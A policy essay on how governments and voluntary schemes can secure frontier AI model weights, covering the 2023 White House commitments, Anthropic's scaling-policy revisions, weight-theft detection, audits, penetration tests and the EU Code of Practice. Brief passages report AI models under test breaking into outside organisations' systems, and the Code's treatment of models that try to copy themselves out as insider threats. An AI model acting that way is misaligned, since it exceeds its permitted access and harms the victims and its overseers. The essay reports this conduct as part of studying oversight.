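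In the third industry, pipelines, the US government had the power to make rules but did not use it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for pipeline security since its founding in 2001. For almost twenty years it relied on voluntary guidelines, which asked companies to identify their critical facilities and protect them better. In 2018, GAO reported that at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered most at risk had said they had no critical facilities. TSA's pipeline security branch had six employees in 2017.

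Before criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's office network in May 2021, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had offered the company a voluntary review of its cybersecurity. The review had not taken place, and Colonial's chief executive told Congress that the pandemic and an office move had delayed it. The criminals used the password of an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. As a precaution, the company shut the pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, for several days. Drivers queued for petrol, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

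TSA issued its first binding order within three weeks, telling pipeline companies to report attacks and put someone in charge of cybersecurity. A second order, in July 2021, prescribed technical measures in detail. Companies protested that many of these measures suited office computers and could disrupt the equipment that runs a pipeline. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the order so that each company proposes its own security plan, gets TSA's approval and must then test whether the plan works. In about fourteen months, American pipeline security went from voluntary guidelines to a direct mandate and then to meta-regulation.

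No public figures show how much safer the orders have made pipelines. The orders did reach companies that had been exempting themselves, which the voluntary guidelines had failed to do. But TSA had held this power all along and used it only after a crisis that millions of people noticed. Before 2021, pipeline companies could reasonably have concluded that it never would, especially given its small staff.

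### How well AI companies kept their promises of 2023

Seven companies made commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on how well they had kept their commitments.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Three questions covered weight security: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues. A company scored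 a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at about 17 percent based on the individual companies' scores, though the paper also gives 22.9 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider threat programme.

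These scores measure what companies disclose, which may be quite different from how secure they are. A company with excellent defences scores zero if it keeps quiet about them, and there are good reasons to do so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three questions. Some of the zeros also mean little, because several of the 16 companies mostly sell products built on other companies' models, and Meta at that time published the weights of its main models for anyone to download. The 17 percent therefore shows that outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had done anything a year and a half after the first ones had signed, but not that security at the leading developers was bad.

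The scores on the other commitments are easier to interpret. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they also do in their advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. Eight companies scored nothing for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although such programmes are usually public. The companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell their products, as one would expect of a scheme in which nobody checked compliance.

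Early signatories scored 69 percent on average and the second group 45 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Association membership may improve behaviour, but it is at least as likely that companies already doing more of this work were more willing to sign and to join. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the early signatories. They also say that the scores can't show whether a company changed its behaviour because of its promise.

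The companies signed while Congress was discussing AI laws and the White House was preparing an executive order, which Biden issued in October 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025. The scoring stopped at the end of 2024, so it covers the period when the threat of American rules was relatively strong. Even then, the promise to protect model weights produced little that outsiders could see.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, ranging from American courts' oversight of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and considered the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest design. Rost presents this as one analyst's judgement, but his test of accountability does fit the White House commitments. The test requires that an outsider be able to see what the company did, make it explain itself and impose some consequence. The 2023 commitments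 provided for none of these, apart from a promise to publish reports on the models themselves.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Such changes are easier to see in the developers' own safety frameworks, which are more specific than the White House commitments. The hope was that naming safeguards in advance would push a company to have them ready sooner. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of these frameworks with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, explains that this did not depend on ironclad commitments, as long as falling short was embarrassing. Responsible Care relied on much the same pressure, though a framework that names its thresholds gives critics more specific grounds for complaint.

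Anthropic's changes are the best documented, partly because the company publishes a list of them. In May 2025, shortly before a release, it narrowed its security standard and called the change a "minor revision". The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now also excludes employees with access to the systems that process model weights, and outsiders do not know how many people that is. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's standard was now weaker than SL3 on this point. The change may have been a reasonable admission of what the company could achieve in time, but a government inspector would at least have asked why Anthropic changed the standard instead of delaying the release.

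The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, which in practice meant pausing if its safeguards fell behind. That promise was still in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

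Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead, the world might end up less safe. It also thought that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change to its policy, the company said the old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged other developers to adopt similar policies, but conceded that other parts of the plan had not worked out as it hoped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do by itself, and adds a published roadmap and regular risk reports, with external review of some of the reports.

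The new version is therefore weaker in one respect but more open, and Anthropic published its candid risk report of August 2026 under it. The company's reasoning also gives some support to the shadow-of-hierarchy argument. It had bound itself in the hope that others would follow, and loosened the commitment when no law had made them do so. Sceptics can reply that a company whose promise was about to become burdensome would give this reason whatever Congress had done.

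OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, but it promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Companies missed some commitments without revising them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything near that amount. By then OpenAI was breaking up the team and spreading its work across other groups. At the Seoul summit of 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025, gave itself three months to finish, missed that deadline and published the final version in August.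 Nobody could penalise either company, and neither seems to have suffered much for falling short.

These examples don't show how often developers loosen their commitments, because a company that keeps a promise doesn't make the news. In some of them, such as xAI's, the company eventually did what it had promised. Anthropic's two changes are more worrying, because both times it loosened a promise that was about to become burdensome.

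### What the cases support together

None of these studies is an experiment, and the schemes differ too much to compare neatly. Looking at them together still helps to separate two things people often mean by a credible threat: the chance that the state will make a rule, and the chance that someone will notice a broken promise.

| Scheme | Threat of binding rules | Outside checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
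| European paper and PVC recycling | Strong at first, then weak | Public targets and yearly reports | Companies kept going; PVC makers beat their recycling target |
| European container standard | Strong, with unclear content | Not reached | Agreement collapsed |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Mainly public pressure | None of the programme itself | No faster improvement than outsiders |
| American nuclear operators | Strong throughout | Peers and a federal regulator | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
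| Defence contractors, 2017 to 2025 | Rule already binding | Few | Some serious overstatement |
| Pipelines before 2021 | Power existed, unused | Few | A third of the riskiest systems claimed to have nothing critical |
| AI commitments of 2023 | Moderate, then weaker | None | Little public evidence on weights |

The chance that a broken promise will be discovered seems to matter at least as much as the chance of a new law. Some defence contractors overstated their security despite a binding rule, while the PVC makers, monitored by a committee, kept their promises after the threat had faded. Short and Toffel's results also suggest this. None of the schemes in the table did well without outside checks, but the table covers only seven schemes, and a deliberate search might find one that did.

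The threat of law remains important for getting companies to agree, and perhaps for making them accept the checks. Pipeline companies could volunteer for reviews for years, but many had none until TSA required them. Nuclear operators accepted intrusive peer reviews soon after a major accident, when they already had a regulator on site. The container case suggests that the threat must be clear enough for firms to know what they are avoiding, and should not favour some firms over others.

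The evidence is thinnest on withdrawn threats, which American developers have arguably faced since January 2025. In the paper and plastics agreements, the companies carried on after the threat faded. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause during a period when federal rules seemed less likely, but much else changed in the AI industry over that period. American chemical plants may offer a better test. When their security programme lapsed in 2023, more than 3,000 plants became free to drop their security plans. Finding out which plants still keep up the expensive parts of those plans would reveal a good deal about how long security lasts after inspections end.

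## How can security rules be enforced when a theft may leave no trace?

A regulator can use the enforcement pyramid, a series of sanctions escalating from persuasion to closure, only if it knows how each firm has behaved. An inspector can see a bad roof in a mine, and a chemical plant's neighbours may smell a leak. But when someone copies a file of model weights, the developer still has its model, the service runs as before, and customers notice nothing.

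Those who might know about a theft have little reason to reveal it. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the developer, but a foreign intelligence service does better if the developer never finds out, because a developer that knows will repair its defences. The developer also has reasons not to look. Monitoring costs money, and discovering a theft that nobody else would have found can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and questions from officials.

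### Thefts that came to light late

Even intelligence agencies miss thefts. In 2016 a CIA programmer copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The agency learned of the loss in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the tools. Its internal inquiry concluded that if they had gone quietly to a foreign state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

Victims sometimes discover a theft when the thief uses what he took. In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading the email of senior American officials using a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret number that proves a login is genuine. The State Department noticed in June and told Microsoft. Almost a year after the break-in, a federal review board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. As with model weights, a copy of a key works as well as the original. But the hackers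 had to use the key on Microsoft's systems, where it left records, whereas a thief can run stolen weights on his own computers, where the developer sees nothing.

AI developers have also discovered thefts late. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. He had started copying files in May 2022, but Google did not discover this until around the end of 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

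In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI staff forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI discovered the breach fairly quickly, and executives told employees that April, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The executives had kept it private because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. Their assessment may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check it at the time.

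A company may also have the evidence and not look at it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic was responsible for these intrusions, not the victim of them, and it published the result. Still, the record of the earliest case had been available for about three months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look.

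The quickest discovery among these cases involved a physical object. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room. The company estimated that it had been there for about two days, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent unless convicted. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the device was installed and that OpenAI added one afterwards. The company has fired the engineer and says it has "no indications" that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, though the strength of that assurance depends on how good its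 records are.

None of these cases is known to have involved the theft of model weights. That could mean developers guard their weights much better than their messages and documents, which is plausible, or that nobody has noticed a theft.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose one developer has weak defences and a 30% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, while another has strong defences and a 5% chance. If a fifth of thefts are detected, the first has a 6% chance of a detected theft each year (30% × 20%) and the second has a 1% chance. The chance of going three years without a detected theft is then about 83% (0.94³) for the first developer and about 97% (0.99³) for the second.

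| | Weak developer | Strong developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a theft each year | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a detected theft each year | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Chance of three years with no detected theft | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Chance of three years with no theft at all | 0.34 | 0.86 |

A developer with weak security and one with strong security will both probably have a clean record, so a clean record is only weak evidence of strong security. An official who began by thinking a developer equally likely to be weak or strong should, after three clean years, put the chance that it is strong at only 54 percent. If every theft were detected, the same record would raise that chance to 71 percent. A weak developer with three clean years has a 59 percent chance of having lost its weights at least once without knowing.

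Nobody knows what share of thefts is discovered, and the one-fifth is only an assumption. Some evidence suggests that victims are poor at finding break-ins themselves. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, reported that in 57 percent of its 2024 cases the victim first heard of the break-in from someone else, such as the police or the attacker, and this figure leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed.

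### Fining the theft or fining the gap

On the same figures, a penalty for losing the weights works badly. Suppose that a security control costs $50 million a year, and that skipping it turns a strong developer into a weak one. The chance of a detected theft then rises from 1 percent a year to 6 percent. A fine that applies only when a theft is detected would have to exceed $1 billion for this 5-point increase to outweigh the certain saving of $50 million.

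Suppose an inspector visits each year and finds the missing control half the time. A $100 million fine for the gap would then cost the developer $50 million on average, which equals the saving from omitting the control. With any larger fine, installing the control is cheaper. The fine can be one tenth the size of a penalty for theft because the inspector is ten times as likely to find the gap as anyone is to detect the extra theft.

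Developers also suffer losses when their weights are stolen, which lowers both of the necessary fines. Skipping the control raises the chance of a theft, detected or not, by 25 percentage points. If each theft costs the developer $100 million, skipping the control costs it an expected $25 million a year. The necessary fines then fall to $500 million and $50 million, still a ratio of ten to one.

A $1 billion fine for theft would have other problems. Fining a company that foreign spies had just robbed would be hard to defend in public, so developers might doubt that a government would do it. A small developer might not be able to pay. The fine would also give developers a reason not to look for thefts. If the weak developer cut back its monitoring so that only a tenth of thefts came to light, its expected fine would fall from $60 million a year to $30 million. The economist Steven Shavell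 argued in 1984 that rules that apply before any harm occurs work better than penalties afterwards when offenders can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape blame.

Traffic police already penalise drunk drivers who haven't hit anyone. Similarly, an AI security regulator should base its warnings and penalties on the state of a developer's defences: whether a test attack got through, how quickly the developer repaired the fault, and whether it told the truth. A theft would be a reason to investigate, and any fine would depend on what the investigators found. Someone would still have to find the gaps in the defences, which is also difficult.

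### Audits

An auditor can review many controls, including some that a staged attack might never test, such as whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave. But an audit is better evidence that a control exists than that it would stop an attacker. The American retailer Target passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and by the end of the year hackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

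Mitch and colleagues found that American security audits had failed in several ways. Some of the scanning tools that check businesses against the payment card standard missed publicly known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. Government audits of how hospitals and insurers protect health records were too narrow to show whether the records were safe. The office responsible lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for its chemical plant programme in more than ten years.

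Security certificates can also be false. In 2026 outsiders gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces this to a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers, and from there to one at LiteLLM, which makes software that Mercor used. It reports an allegation that fake security credentials played a part at LiteLLM. The outsiders could use the model but, as far as is known, did not obtain its weights. An audit of Anthropic alone could easily have missed a weakness two suppliers away.

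Audits are still useful for SL1 and SL2, where specialists largely agree on what a developer should do and a checklist can cover most of it. They are weakest against attackers who study the checklist.

### Tests that imitate an attacker

A penetration test, or staged break-in, gives better evidence of a developer's security than the absence of detected thefts. Suppose a test team breaks into developers with weak security 80 percent of the time and those with strong security 20 percent of the time. If the team fails, an official who initially thought weak and strong security equally likely can be 80 percent confident that the developer's security is strong. Three years without a detected theft would raise that confidence to only 54 percent.

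The result depends on whom the testers imitate. The Bank of England launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014 because ordinary penetration tests were not showing how banks would cope with serious attackers. It works roughly as follows:

1. The regulator selects a bank, and they agree which of its services matter most, such as payments.
2. A specialist company studies who would want to attack those services and how they usually operate.
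3. A team of testers imitates those attackers against the bank's working systems. Only a few people at the bank know, so the test also shows whether its staff notice.
4. The bank agrees a plan of repairs with the regulator, which follows it up.

The bank hires and pays the outside companies, as the plants in Gujarat did, but it must choose accredited ones, and the regulator follows the test throughout. The test has no pass mark, so a bank has less reason to arrange an easy one, and the regulator can escalate if the bank is slow to make repairs. Since January 2025, EU law has required many larger financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years.

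In a version for frontier developers, testers could try to copy a dummy file protected by the same defences as the weights. Intelligence agencies could supply the second step. This would suit SL3 and perhaps SL4.

Testing can find security holes but can't prove that none remain. Testers have weeks or months, while a state can keep trying for years, long enough to get an agent hired. Testers also obey the law, so they won't threaten an engineer's family. The Bank's summaries of CBEST results still list basic faults such as unpatched software and badly managed accounts. Testers report whatever faults they find, so these lists don't show that the scheme fails, but no public figures show how much safer the tested banks have become. Similarly, Mitch and colleagues could not say which of the seven American regimes they studied produced the best security, because there was too little public data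 on how secure the firms were.

Government teams can also run such tests. In early 2023, a team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into a federal agency's network as an exercise and stayed for months. The defenders did not work out how much of the network the team had reached. Government teams don't depend on the developer for payment and could use secret intelligence. But they need staff, and CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025.

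No government body oversaw the most public security test of an AI developer so far. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic. It worked under Anthropic's standing invitation to outside researchers (Chowdhary 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral got into some sales, personnel and IT systems through software from outside suppliers, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach the model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

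Each side had something to gain from its version of events. Cathedral sells security to government agencies, and its headline figure of under 12 hours covers only the successful phase. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral had already spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. If a regulator had overseen the test, as in CBEST, there would at least be an agreed record of what the testers accessed.

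*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This is much better than missing the activity altogether, but it means that Anthropic missed part of what a small start-up did, at least until the start-up told it. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws, but, like a clean record, that is weak evidence that nobody did.

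Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though every company finds this hard. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his assessment and adds that Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion and switched off the affected software until the suppliers had fixed it. Cathedral found a gap before anyone is known to have exploited it, and Anthropic closed it. An enforcement system should produce many more findings like this, preferably with less dispute over them.

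### Reports, insiders and tip-offs

Regulators also rely on people to report thefts, but the law mostly requires companies to report other things. Most breach-reporting laws protect people whose personal data has leaked. Model weights are not usually personal data, which helps to explain why OpenAI could keep the 2023 break-in to itself. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days, but that period begins only when the company decides that the attack matters to investors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, by which time a report would come too late to help much.

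Some companies hide breaches that they are legally required to report. Hackers took the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, and the company paid them $100,000 and said nothing for a year. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. A reporting rule therefore needs a clearly heavier penalty for concealment than for the lapse itself. American aviation uses a gentler method. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA's confidential system have generally escaped penalties for them. Pilots usually know when they have made a mistake, but developers can't report a theft they haven't discovered. The reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is building will face the same limit, and it may do more good if it also collects reports of near misses.

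Whistleblowers can report gaps that the company already knows about. The Pentagon contractor MORSECORP settled over its false security score because an insider sued under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, in his case about $850,000. The law covers false claims for government money, so it would reach an AI developer only through its federal contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had warned its board that the company's protection against foreign spies was inadequate, and that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied the connection. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and they couldn't have judged his warning without seeing the defences. Someone who reports weak protection of model weights would need an official who is cleared to hear the details and has the power to send in testers.

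Governments can sometimes discover a theft through intelligence on the thief. By 2014, Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network, and it warned the Americans when it saw the group attack the State Department. In 2015, Western officials reportedly alerted Twitter that an employee might be working for Saudi Arabia. Four years later, the Justice Department announced charges against him and two others over passing users' private information to the Saudi government (*Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). A similar warning could be the only way a developer learns that a foreign laboratory has its weights.

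A warning only helps if someone acts on it. In September 2015 the FBI telephoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers were in its network. The technician who took the call was not sure it was genuine, and the party did not grasp how serious the break-in was until the following spring. Agencies may also hold back a warning, or make it vague, to protect the spy or the intercept behind it. A regulator will seldom be able to justify a fine with such intelligence, because the developer would want to see the evidence and showing it could expose the source.

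Public warnings tend to come late. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI date the copying of American models through their outputs to at least late 2024, almost two years before this warning, though developers may have received private briefings sooner. Developers had records of this copying because it passes through their own services, but they would have no such records of a thief running stolen weights.

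### Who can vouch for defences against a leading state?

At SL4 and SL5 a developer needs someone to confirm that its defences would hold against the world's best intelligence services. Private auditors and testers can't do this alone, because they don't know those services' secret methods and no customer can afford to have them imitate a state for years. Developers would probably need the national security community's help both to reach SL5 and to prove that they had.

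In the United States, the obvious candidate to examine developers' security is the National Security Agency. It regularly breaks into foreign networks and already certifies encryption equipment for protecting classified information. But it also keeps some software flaws secret to use them for spying, and it might not want to tell a developer about a flaw it still uses. Developers may hesitate to let a spy agency study their networks, and their foreign customers may trust them less if they do. Intelligence agencies have also failed to protect their own secrets, as the theft of the CIA's hacking tools in 2016 shows.

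The British government worried that equipment from the Chinese company Huawei might make the country's telephone networks easier to attack. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearance examined its products. Huawei paid for the centre, but from 2014 a board under a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw it and published an annual report. In 2019 the board said that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks over the long term. The case shows that a company can pay for an evaluation and still get an unwelcome verdict if the evaluators answer to someone else. The evaluators did not try to certify that the products could resist every attack, so the case doesn't show that such certification is possible.

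Developers could pay for a similar centre to test how they protect their weights, with security-cleared staff and an oversight board that includes intelligence officials but does not answer only to them. Its certificate would have to be narrow, listing which attackers the testers imitated, which systems they tested and for how long, and when the result expires. A new data centre, a new supplier or a major improvement in attackers' AI tools would be a reason to retest early.

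## How does the EU Code of Practice join voluntary signing to binding law?

Unlike the American partnerships, the EU's 2024 AI Act legally requires developers to secure their most capable models. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Developers can choose how to comply, and the usual way is to sign a Code of Practice that they helped to write.

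### From the Act to the Code

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the frontier developers. Article 55 requires them to:

- test each model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

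The Act does not define "adequate". Lawmakers left the detail to a code, which independent experts drafted under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the first consultation and more than 300 on each of the first two drafts. The drafters worked under the threat that the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the final Code in July 2025 and soon confirmed that it was adequate.

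Signing makes a developer's position more predictable. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep their promises under the Code, and it can take those promises into account when it sets a fine. But signing is not a complete defence, because following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a company can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Refusing to sign therefore gives a developer little except the freedom to argue for a different method.

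In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company's voluntary effort depends on the chance of a mandate and on what the mandate would cost it. In the EU the mandate already exists, but its cost is uncertain because it depends on how the AI Office interprets "adequate" and whether the office can tell when a developer falls short.

### What signatories promise about security

In the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories promise to protect a model against theft during development and until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. If open models keep improving quickly, this exemption could apply to a closed model fairly soon after its launch.

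Each signatory first writes a "Security Goal", which lists the attackers that its defences should stop. It must include two kinds:

- **Outsiders without state backing.** The Code describes an operation by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.
- **Insiders.** These include resentful employees, senior managers and researchers, industrial spies who have got a job at the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Accidental leaks count too.

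The Code's list of threat actors does not include foreign states. Signatories must add any "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects an intelligence service to attack it should plan for that, but the company decides which attackers to expect.

The signatory then has to meet its goal, using safeguards from an appendix to the chapter:

| Area | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, filters for suspicious email, prompt software updates |
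| Model weights | A register of every device holding a copy, alerts when someone copies the weights elsewhere, encryption, restricted access to data centres |
| Software that can reach the weights | Security review, limits on how fast data can leave, a check at least every six months on who has access |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, isolated environments for running models |
| Assurance | Staged attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of staff integrity, a team that responds to intrusions |

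A company can replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its report to the AI Office on that model. It can also introduce safeguards in stages as its models become more capable. This is meta-regulation, much like the American pipeline rules of 2022, except that pipeline companies need the regulator's approval for their plans. The AI Office usually receives a developer's report when the model goes on sale, and does not have to approve it first.

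The provision on independent security review is weak. Signatories need outside reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate", so a developer with a large security team could conclude that it needs none. The rules on testing what a model can do are stricter. They require independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office is therefore likely to receive better outside evidence about a model's abilities than about how easily someone could steal it.

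The reporting rule is much stronger. A signatory must tell the AI Office about a theft of model weights within five days of becoming aware of it. The rule also covers unauthorised access to the weights and reasonable suspicions. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The rule covers far more thefts than California's does.

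Signatories must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and of any revision, and explain how and why they changed it. If the Code had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to explain to a regulator why it was narrowing its security standard shortly before a release.

### RAND's third level without its name

The drafters at first tied the security goal to RAND's scale. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for defences "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" and encouraged companies expecting state attacks to aim for SL4 or above. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the third draft, still used SL3 as the minimum. The final Code mentions RAND's report only once, as an example of guidance that companies might compare their defences with when reporting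 to the AI Office.

However, the final Code's description of outside attackers is almost the same as RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop, with euros in place of dollars. The minimum is therefore still roughly SL3 when judged by the attackers. Other details changed more:

| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| State attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects them | Covered only if the company lists them |
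| Unpublished research methods | Protected along with the weights | Listed safeguards mainly cover the weights |
| Outside security review | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Technical standards | Several named for each area | Company explains how far it follows relevant ones |
| AI models that might steal or sabotage | Not in the security commitment | Treated as insiders |

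The last change made the Code stronger, and the incidents of 2026, in which models under test broke into outside systems, suggest that the drafters were right to make it. Most of the other changes gave companies more discretion. Dropping the SL3 label also makes it harder for outsiders to compare companies, because each company now writes its own goal.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have achieved even this minimum, given their reported ratings. Anthropic's August risk report left sophisticated insiders out of scope, although the Code's definition of insiders includes senior researchers and managers. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a fuller account or be relying on the option to introduce safeguards in stages. An official checking whether signatories keep their promises would have good reason to start with this question.

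### Who signed and who refused

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon and IBM were also on the first official list, which included no Chinese developers. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and objected to requirements that might expose trade secrets.

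xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code harmed innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It has therefore made the same security promises as OpenAI or Google, but it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The security commitment probably wasn't the main obstacle, since it ends once a company publishes a model's weights, and Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models.

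No company gave the protection of model weights as its main reason for not signing, which is some evidence that the security chapter requires little beyond what developers already planned to do. Another possible explanation is that companies expected nobody to check whether they complied.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical talks with developers are its "first tool of choice", and that it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Those powers form something close to an enforcement pyramid:

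1. The AI Office asks for information and documents.
2. It demands access to a model and evaluates it.
3. It requires the developer to reduce a risk. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding.
4. It fines the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
5. It restricts the model's sale in the EU, or orders the developer to withdraw or recall it.

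The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. This matters in security because officials can easily prove that a company did not answer, even if they struggle to prove that a defence is inadequate.

The maximum fine is large enough to change a developer's decisions. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion. If leaving out a control saves it $50 million, even a 1-in-30 chance of that fine would cancel the saving. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be 1 in 3. The deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on how often the AI Office finds gaps and how severely it is willing to punish them.

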